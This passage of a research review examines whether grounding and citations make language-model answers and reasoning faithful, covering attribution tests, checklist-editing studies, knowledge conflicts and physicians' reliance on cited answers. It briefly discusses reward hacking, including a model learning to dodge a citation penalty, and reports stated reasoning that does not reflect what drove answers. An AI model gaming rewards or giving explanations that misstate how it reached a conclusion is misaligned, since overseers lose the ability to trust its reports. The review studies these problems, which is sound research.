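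The search agents learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for final answers that matched a reference. Khan and Bhuyan detected no improvement in the agents' ability to cite where they found their answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch did about as well as the base model, and R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets, though only the three-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because no part of the reward depended on whether the citation was right.

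The study could reliably detect shifts of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, a drop that large would halve the base model's rate, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but the agents might cite differently when they choose what to read.

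They propose adding the test to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. I expect a model would learn, at least partly, to avoid the penalty without making more use of the sources it cites.

 The planted words always came at the end of a passage, so ignoring stray fragments there would be enough to avoid the penalty.

### What a moved citation proves

The model can't have got Heath Ledger's name from the cartoon summary, because it gave the same answer before anyone planted the words. But the experiment doesn't show where the name came from. The model may have remembered it from training and then looked for a passage with similar words. It may equally have read it in the Ledger article and then chosen the citation by matching words. The citation would move in either case, but only the first is post-rationalisation.

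Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have cited the cartoon passage because it was following its instruction to answer only from the passages. The words they planted there did contain part of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

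The test also misses the case that worries people most, in which a model remembers an answer and then cites the passage that best supports it. Anyone who opens the cartoon summary can see that it doesn't support the claim, but this kind of citation is harder to spot. Planting a few words elsewhere may not change it, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model's citations are faithful.

Evidence from inside a model also points to matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* gave Llama-3.1-8B short questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. It then swapped activations between the two runs to find which ones controlled whether the model added a citation. The citation depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

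The researchers also strengthened the relevant parts of the network by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on whether the answers were right. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. It doesn't establish that the answers came from memory, because the study did not trace how the model produced them. The study also covers a single small model, mostly with one document at a time.

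A larger model's citations depend partly on how its sources are formatted. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) selected 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact from records of GPT-5.4's web searches. They rewrote one document in each pair in two versions, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists or tables, and had the model rewrite its final answer using each version. The structured version received an average of 0.50 more citations per answer than the plain one, while the other document in the pair lost almost none. It remained unclear whether layout affects a document's chance of being cited at all. When they repeated the test with identical inputs, 15% of the model's decisions about whether to cite a document changed.

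A clear layout may help a model use a document, so the extra citations may still be faithful. But when several sources support a fact, a reader shouldn't infer much from which one the answer cites.

### Removing documents to see what changes

A more direct test is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to write it. For example, if a model misreads a dosage table, no passage supports its answer, but the table still caused it. A removal test can lead a reviewer to that table.

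Their method splits the supplied text into sentences and removes a random half of them, on average, each time. It then calculates the probability *p* that the model would still write the same statement. After 32 such trials, it fits the formula

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *v* is 1 for a sentence that stays and 0 for one that goes, and *b* is a constant. Each weight *w* is that sentence's score. Suppose the model would write "8.9 mg" with a probability of 98%, and the line from the label has a weight of 4. Removing that line cuts the probability to about 47%.

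Thirty-two trials can be enough even for a text of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of those sentences. The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, and it needs access to the model's probabilities. The scores seem useful, since Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were right when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole text.

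The method can miss an indirect source. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the test. Removing the document that gives his birth year may then not affect the second sentence, even though his age was ultimately derived from that document.

#### The Ed Wood example

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove one whole document at a time and let the model write a new answer. Their score for each document is

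φ = 0.8Δ*a* + 0.2Δ*c*.

Here Δ*a* is the share of distinct words in the old and new answers combined that appear in only one of them. Δ*c* is the same measure for citations. A score of 0 means the two answers have the same distinct words or citations, and 1 means they have none in common.

They illustrate it with the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A model with three billion parameters received ten documents, correctly answered that both were American, and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. An ordinary citation check would give this answer full marks. The removal test gave a different picture:

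| | Above the influence threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited documents | 1 | 1 |
| Uncited documents | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi conclude that seven uncited documents shifted the output, while one cited document influenced it only weakly. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer.

The scores don't support such a sharp contrast. The threshold is normally the median score for the question, so a document counts as weak only relative to the others. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the "weak" cited document must have scored about 0.7 or more. Removing almost any document changed nearly all the wording, but an answer can be reworded and still mean the same thing. If "Yes" becomes "Yes, both were American", the two answers share one word out of four, so Δ*a* is 0.75 even though the answer is the same.

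This is also a single example. Faizan and Alharthi evaluated 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test for that run because of the resources it required. The example shows that a clean set of citations can omit documents that affect the output, but not how often this happens.

#### Facts that appear more than once

Removal tests can also make a source look unimportant when it isn't. If a drug label and a hospital protocol both give a dose, a researcher can remove either one and the model can still find the dose in the other. Each document then appears to have no influence, even if the model relied on one of them.

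Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents such as reports and financial filings. In one survey report, the finding that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and the text on page 7, and again in another chart and sentence on page 34. The researchers took questions that models had answered correctly and hid either the location the benchmark lists as the source or every copy they had found.

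| Model | Still right with the listed source hidden | Still right with all known copies hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the listed source was removed, but not when every copy of the fact was removed. A test that removes only the listed source would wrongly suggest that these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues selected questions whose facts had copies. In a more representative sample, about a fifth of the questions had a copy outside the listed source.

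ContextCite's scores had the same weakness. When a fact had copies, the listed source scored about a third of what it would have without them, because the method divided the credit between the source and the copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had anticipated that repeated information could cause problems.

This makes removing the cited passage a poor test for when to abstain. Suppose a system hides the passage it cited, asks the question again and declines to answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the listed source, this rule would reject 86% of its correct answers to questions where the fact was repeated, compared with 16% where it appeared only once.

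Hiding every copy of the fact shows whether the answer depends on the fact being somewhere in the documents, but, as Yuan and colleagues stress, it can't show which copy the model read. The model's memory can also act as a copy, and nobody can remove that one. If a model still answers "8.9 mg" without the label, it may have ignored the label when it was there, or it may have read it then and relied on memory only once it was gone.

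### When an unfaithful citation does harm

An unfaithful citation is often harmless to a user who checks the source, as with a starting dose that the current label confirms.

The risk is greater when the guidance has changed since the model's training. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which the consensus had changed, and all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such change. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The 2025 version dropped the recommendation after the withdrawal of the drug's FDA approval for urothelial cancer, which includes most bladder cancer.

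Suppose a model recommends the drug based on the 2024 advice from its training data, but cites the 2025 guideline. The citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful, and a doctor who opens the guideline will not find the recommendation. A system that requires exact quotations should catch the mistake earlier, because the guideline contains no supporting passage to quote.

If the 2024 guideline is still in the collection, the model can cite that instead. The passage then supports the claim word for word, and the doctor will notice the problem only if she checks the date or knows about the change. A model that faithfully read the old guideline would make the same mistake, so removing outdated documents matters more here than making citations faithful. But memory can add to the danger if it leads the model to choose the old guideline over the new one.

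Many guideline revisions are subtler than the removal of a drug. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline for each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9% into its advice. The smaller Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 58.5%, and 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content.

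These failures don't prove that the models relied on memory, since the old recommendation was also in the prompt. Common errors included leaving out a condition or getting the strength of the recommendation wrong. Such an answer can look well supported, and a doctor has to compare it closely with the new text to find the error. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers. Of the 144 that had not fully incorporated the change, 61 were clinically incorrect.

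Unfaithful citations also matter to an organisation that needs to predict how a system will behave when its sources change. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 200 questions about doses, and both give correct, supported answers to all of them. One takes the doses from the labels, while the other recalls them from training and then finds matching citations. If a manufacturer later changes a dose, the hospital can expect only the first system to follow the new label.

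The hospital can look for this difference by changing a dose in a test copy of a label and asking the question again. Wallat and colleagues' account of faithfulness includes a similar condition, that a model should change its answer or draw on other evidence if the relevant information in a cited document changes. In Setiawan's experiment with altered passages, small models told to use only the supplied text gave the planted answer to about a quarter of the questions. That was a failure because the planted text was wrong, but a hospital needs the model to follow the text when a label has changed. Well-known doses are the most informative to alter because a model is most likely to have memorised them.

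## Does grounding make the reasoning from evidence to conclusion more faithful?

Changing a dose on a test label can show whether a model follows the label, because a single line contains the whole answer. Many questions can't be answered from a single line. A model has to combine two biographies to say whether two film directors shared a nationality, and it may have to weigh conflicting evidence from a label, a guideline and a blood test to say whether a patient can safely take a drug. Citations can support the individual facts, but the reader depends on the model's stated reasoning to connect them to the conclusion.

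As with citations, a reader can check whether the model's stated reasoning agrees with the documents, but not whether it describes how the model reached its conclusion. Most research on retrieval measures agreement with the documents.

### Agreement between documents, reasoning and answer

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured agreement in search agents, which alternate between writing down their reasoning, searching and reading the results until they answer. They defined three kinds of faithfulness:

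- Think-search faithfulness means that each search looks for something the preceding reasoning identified as missing.
- Information-think faithfulness means that the reasoning after a search is a valid summary of the results or a valid deduction from them.
- Think-answer faithfulness means that the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

They tested Search-R1 and ReSearch, two of the agents whose citations Khan and Bhuyan examined with planted words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning used the retrieved text properly, a measure called information-think faithfulness. On HotpotQA's multi-step questions, Search-R1 scored 0.564 and ReSearch 0.586, so roughly four in ten steps failed. Both scored about 0.7 on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough. The agents more reliably searched for what they said they needed, scoring about 0.81 on HotpotQA for think-search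 faithfulness.

A step can fail without containing a false statement. One version of Search-R1 scored only 0.236 on HotpotQA, although its answers were as accurate as those of the standard version. Zhou and colleagues read some of its output and found that it often went straight from the search results to the next query without discussing what it had read. The low score therefore partly reflects reasoning that the agent never wrote down, which is still a problem because a reviewer can't follow it.

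Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a reward of 1 for a right answer plus up to 0.05 for reasoning that used the retrieved text. Across seven sets of questions, average information-think faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of right answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. Faithfulness improved less on multi-step questions, which matter most for complex decisions. The average rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on the four multi-step sets, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 on the three sets of simpler questions.

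These results came from training that rewarded only right answers at first and phased in the faithfulness reward later. When the researchers rewarded faithfulness from the start, the average faithfulness score reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward without doing what it is meant to encourage. That may be right, but 43.3% is no worse than the original agent's accuracy, so the extra faithfulness did not clearly lower accuracy.

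Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, studied this trade-off directly. They gave models a fixed set of documents, some of them irrelevant, and trained them to write a plan, list the documents they would rely on, reason from those documents and then answer. The reward covered the format, the choice of documents, the answer and four checks by a language model:

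- The reasoning follows the plan.
- It cites only the listed documents.
- The cited documents support its claims.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.

The table shows the results on MuSiQue, a difficult set of multi-step questions, for four sizes of the same model.

| Model size (parameters) | Right answers, before training | Right answers, after | Judged faithful, before | Judged faithful, after |
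|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.9% | 26.9% | 5.1% | 28.4% |
| 3 billion | 12.0% | 41.4% | 24.3% | 58.7% |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 83.9% |

The training failed on the smallest model, but accuracy and faithfulness rose together on the others. The training also rewarded right answers, so we can't tell from the table whether more faithful reasoning caused the higher accuracy. The largest model's reasoning was judged faithful in 83.9% of cases, but only 53.1% of its answers were marked right, so at least 30.8% of its responses combined apparently faithful reasoning with an answer marked wrong. Some of those answers may have been right but worded differently, since the scoring required an exact match.

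In both studies, the model that rewarded the reasoning during training also graded the final results, which may exaggerate the improvement. The scores also don't show whether the reasoning produced the answer.

### Removing the evidence behind a forecast

Forecasting is a good way to test whether evidence affects a model's conclusion, because the model has to weigh several news articles, and removing one that mattered should change the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran this test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. For each of 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and measured how much the stated probability changed. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed beyond its normal variation between runs.

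If the reasoning described what drove the forecast, removing an article that changed the forecast more should also change the reasoning more. Across 1,303 pairs of a question and a removed article, the correlation between the two changes was only 0.215, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always rise together. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 pairs, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation.

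Both figures are imprecise measures of unfaithfulness. The comparison counts shared words and characters, so it would barely register a change from "likely" to "unlikely" in the reasoning. Each forecast averaged only three runs, so some of the 460 shifts could have occurred by chance. Sarfati and colleagues subtracted random variation from the changes in reasoning but not from the changes in the forecast. Still, a reviewer who read the reasoning in those 107 cases would probably not have learned that the missing article mattered.

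The model acknowledged evidence much more often when the researchers had added it. They inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into each of 489 questions. The article swayed the forecast and was cited in the reasoning in 81.2% of cases, and swayed it without being mentioned in only 2.5%. Displaying sources is useful here because a reader can open the misleading article and judge it. The reader would have to do this, because the model accepted almost any plausible article.

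A further experiment suggests that the written reasoning contributed little to the forecasts. The researchers made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of questions in the main test set, this immediate answer matched the one the model usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected only 4% of the immediate answers that were wrong.

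The model had the articles under both conditions, so this doesn't mean that it ignored them. The smaller model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% when they didn't. Some of that gap may arise because well-reported events are easier to predict, but it still suggests that documents can largely determine a conclusion while the displayed reasoning has little effect on it.

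*DocTrace* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for questions about long documents. Its system links each reasoning step to particular blocks of text or images. Hiding the cited blocks changed 82.8% of answers that had been correct, while hiding the same number of uncited blocks changed only 9.6%. This is convincing evidence that the answers depended on the cited material, but it doesn't test whether they also depended on the reasoning steps the system displayed.

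### Correcting a model's checklist

Some systems replace free-form reasoning with a checklist or rubric. A benefits office could have a model record whether an applicant meets each condition and then give a verdict. An official who found a wrong entry would correct it and expect the verdict to reflect the correction.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether grounding makes this reasoning more faithful, using twelve open models and four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into a verdict. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, each worth a set number of points. Changing a two-point item from true to false should therefore lower the grade by two points. The researchers left the student's answer in the prompt, replaced the model's rubric with an edited one, and asked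 for the grade again.

The table shows how often the verdict matched the intermediate steps before and after the edit, both averaged across the twelve models and for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | What the researchers edited | All models, before | All models, after | Largest model, before | Largest model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
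| Fact-checking claims | Checklist of sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 29% | 48% | 66% | 77% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step record of the program | 46% | 30% | 74% | 17% |

On average, the models followed the edited steps in only 30% to 58% of cases. Larger models followed them more often on the rubric task, because a model can hardly get the grade without adding up the items. Size didn't help on the program task, where the largest model could work out the output from the code and followed the edited record only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues conclude that capable models bypass the displayed steps when they have another way to reach the answer. A clinical model that already remembers the usual treatment can likewise reach an answer without using the displayed steps.

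A model that could still see the original question had good reason to ignore many of the edits, because they put an error into a correct checklist. But the models generally followed these harmful edits more often than edits that fixed a real mistake, which is the opposite of what a reviewer needs. The researchers could correct only checklists that a model had got wrong, so harder cases may explain part of this difference.

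Stronger instructions had mixed results. Somov and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to treat the displayed steps as the ultimate truth. The share of cases in which its verdict matched the steps both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for fact-checking. Asking a model to justify itself may not help either. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 100 short texts as positive or negative and had to explain why each step was necessary. Its answers depended on 15.4% of the steps, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary prompt.

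When the model had to pass its checklist to an external program that applied the rule and decided the verdict, consistency after an edit dropped by less than three percentage points in most cases. Without the program, the drop averaged about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks.

Designers who display a checklist should therefore have software calculate the verdict from it wherever a fixed rule exists. In the veterans' appeal, for example, a program could take the answer to "Is a federal agency a party?" and apply the 60-day limit. If a lawyer corrected that answer, the deadline would change. The model could still fill in the checklist to suit a conclusion it had already reached, so someone has to check the entries against the sources. A program also can't decide whether a drug's benefit outweighs a risk of bleeding if the guideline leaves that to the doctor's judgement.

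The study used open models from 2024 and 2025, with the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode switched off. Newer models may follow corrections more reliably, which a buyer can test by editing a few checklists.

### When documents contradict what the model knows

If a document agrees with what a model learned in training, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore substitutes false answers into passages, as Setiawan did, to create 99,094 contradictions. For instance, an altered passage about Lourdes says that the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared in 1858 to Kiyomori, instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous. A model that still answers "Bernadette" has relied on its training rather than the passage.

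*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Introducing contradictions by replacing key names in the supplied text reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 56%. Adding irrelevant passages that resembled the question reduced it almost as much, to 59%.

How often a model follows a document over its own memory depends heavily on how the document is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name, with a 2024 study in which models followed fluent false documents 96% of the time. A swapped name can leave text that looks wrong, such as "Amritsar, Illinois" in one of Ju and colleagues' examples. An outdated guideline has no such flaw, so the 2024 result probably better predicts what a model will do when one remains in a hospital's collection.

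Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether newer models at least tell the user about the contradiction. They selected 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reliably answer, then generated documents that argued for a wrong answer. One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest who needs pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. The false document recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs, and cites a list of medical references.

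In multiple-choice tests, the models usually adopted the false answer from these documents. Across this set and two older ones, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude did the reverse. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer.

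As with Setiawan's altered passages, a model can adopt the false answer without breaching a cite-or-abstain rule, but a doctor would want to know that the model's own knowledge pointed to a different procedure. In a test with realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, where a warning mattered most.

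Even when a model discusses a conflict, its reasoning may not explain how it chose a side. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, showed eight models false documents alongside 200 factual questions and varied the instructions. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one instruction and rejected it under another. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784 on average) as in pairs that reached the same answer (0.817). Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

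The method exaggerates the resemblance because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before making the comparison, and these are the words most likely to explain the choice. In one example, a false document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. In both responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he had discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one it then suggested that another man of that name might be a politician, and in the other it said that the claim didn't match what it knew. A reader can see which source Claude followed, but not why the same facts led it to opposite conclusions.

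### The missing comparison

No published study appears to directly compare how faithful a model's reasoning is with and without retrieval, or with and without a citation rule. The claim that grounding makes reasoning more faithful is therefore untested.

Studies of retrieval usually define faithfulness as agreement with the retrieved text, which is one obstacle to answering this question. *MuninAI* compared its system with and without retrieval, but could not score the version without retrieval because there were no documents to check its claims against. Liu and colleagues defined some output formats that omit the list of chosen documents, which is close to removing a citation rule. But their judge applies fewer checks to those formats and still measures agreement with the retrieved text.

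More accurate quotations do not show that a model's reasoning is more faithful. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), a small model extracted information from accident narratives and quoted its evidence. Adding retrieval raised the share of quotations that appeared word for word in the narrative by 5.42 percentage points, but the paper warns against treating this as evidence of more faithful reasoning.

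Hint tests avoid the obstacle because they work with or without documents. Researchers could give one model the same clinical cases with and without retrieved guidelines, and with and without a rule that it must cite them. They would then add a doctor's mistaken guess to each prompt. If the guess changed fewer answers when the model had guidelines, that would show that documents make the model harder to mislead. Showing that its reasoning had become more faithful would also require the model to acknowledge the guess more often when the guess did change its answer.

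## Do human reviewers catch the remaining errors?

When a wrong answer passes the automatic checks, the human reviewer can stop it only if she opens the source, notices the problem and trusts her own judgement over the system's. Fok and Weld's case for checkable sources depends on reviewers doing this, but they often don't.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary information. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a medical example by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when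 it was wrong. Even very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Real screening systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on these readings, so the drop could be much smaller in a hospital. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. But the radiologists had no written source to compare with the suggestion, and a cite-or-abstain system is supposed to provide one.

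### Do people open the sources?

Users of ordinary chatbots mostly don't catch the remaining errors. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Even on ChatGPT, where the rates were highest, the students hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

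Twelve students are a very small sample, and a question about why leaves change colour gives people little reason to check the answer. But higher stakes may not make people check more. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which participants clicked at least one source 22% to 28% of the time in a general question-answering task, but only about 7% of the time with health questions.

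Links can increase trust even if they are useless. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-written search results on subjects such as inflation, gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw results with reference links, which were randomly either valid or invalid (broken or invented). The links increased trust in the results and willingness to share them, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones.

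Most participants therefore seem either to have missed the bad links or not to have minded them. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show which. Links also made people click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some checking. The effect on trust varied by subject, and Li and Aral found no significant increase for the questions about healthcare and vaccines.

The presence of a citation is a poor reason to trust an answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the medical answers that Google's AI Overviews display above search results. Answers without citations scored about as well on physicians' marking schemes as answers with them, and accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the answer.

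#### A study in which most people looked

Warren and Shklovski's own experiment had a very different result. They gave 208 paid participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, gave its level of certainty and provided two evidence documents. Its verdict was wrong for half the claims. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

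The interface explains part of the difference. The documents were on the same page and opened with one click, so nobody had to leave the task and search a website for the relevant line. There were also only two documents, whereas ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in Ouyang and Narechania's test.

The task mattered too. Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research", so checking was part of their job. In an early trial, Warren and colleagues had instead asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and participants often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI system. Unlike people paid to assess claims, a nurse who wants a dose before her next patient has to interrupt her work to check the answer.

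Participants who saw an explanation were less likely to check all the evidence. 55% to 57% of those who saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty opened all of it, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation. A fluent explanation apparently made the evidence seem less necessary, but it did not make people follow wrong verdicts significantly more often.

Opening the documents also didn't prevent mistakes. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The real rate of over-reliance could be higher, because they faced no penalty for asking for more research. Some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign that its source was respectable, although the researchers had removed all information about the sources.

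### What physicians did with CORA's citations

The best evidence on professional reviewers comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions using clinical guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it used. In this study, CORA used Llama-4 Scout to write its answers, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers.

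Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The physicians therefore had to judge every citation, a step chatbot users can skip.

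The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. But every physician followed the same sequence, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. Also, no group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed.

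#### The two reliance measures

Average accuracy combines the benefit of following good advice with the harm of following bad advice. Chanda and colleagues therefore use two measures, each limited to cases in which the physician's reaction could change the result:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which she switched to CORA's answer.
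- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed CORA would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were neither deferring blindly nor ignoring the advice. The published counts imply the following results:

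| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on review, because when CORA and the physician's initial answer were both wrong, reading the citations never led her to the right answer. Physicians avoided CORA's errors only when they had already known the right answer. A few of the 44 may have recognised that CORA was wrong without knowing what was right, but the multiple-choice format gave them no way to withhold an answer and look further.

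Review that depends on what the reviewer already knows would weaken if clinicians lost skills through using AI. An early sign of this comes from a colonoscopy study, described by Sánchez, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals had introduced AI that points out growths called adenomas. In examinations without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of cases in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those six months could explain the drop.

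#### When a wrong answer looked supported

The physicians' reactions depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

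Citations that seemed supportive helped physicians accept good advice. But when CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where its citations looked convincing, compared with only 2 of 25 where it had no apparent support.

These groups are very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was sure that CORA was wrong may have been less willing to call a passage supportive, despite instructions to judge support separately. Her confidence would then explain both the rating and her refusal to switch. Questions with misleading citations may also have been harder.

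Chanda and colleagues blame the display of citations for making wrong answers look well founded, rather than the physicians' judgement of those citations. But their claim that no cited source could truly have supported a wrong answer goes too far. An outdated guideline can support one, and so can a rule quoted without its exception. A physician may read such a passage correctly and still be misled.

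Trusting citations that looked supportive was also sensible on average. When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases if a citation looked supportive, and in 50 of 75 if none did. The physicians lost more answers by rejecting CORA's right answer (61 times) than by giving up their own right answer for its wrong one (17 times). Those 17 could still matter more in practice, because the physicians would not have made these mistakes without the system.

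The study does not cover how people handle refusals. CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions (45.5%), and Chanda and colleagues drew their questions only from that group. A strict cite-or-abstain system with the same documents would have declined to answer more than half of the 4,855 questions.

### How many wrong answers would get through?

CORA's results allow a rough estimate of what review adds to a cite-or-abstain system. The calculation uses four assumptions:

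- The system shows reviewers 700 answers, of which 54 are wrong, as in the earlier worked example of a gate.
- Half of the wrong answers have a citation that looks supportive. In the CORA study, the published percentages imply 46 of 92.
- Reviewers react as CORA's physicians did. A wrong answer led to a wrong final decision in 38 of 46 cases when a citation looked supportive, and in 23 of 46 when none did.
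- Reviewers examine the citations for every answer.

The expected number of wrong answers that end in a wrong decision is then

27 × 38/46 + 27 × 23/46 ≈ 36.

Review would therefore stop 18 of the 54 errors, or a third. The estimate changes if the assumptions do:

| Assumption changed | Errors that get through, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Every wrong answer has a citation that looks supportive | 45 |
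| Reviewers examine a random quarter of the answers and accept the rest | 49 |

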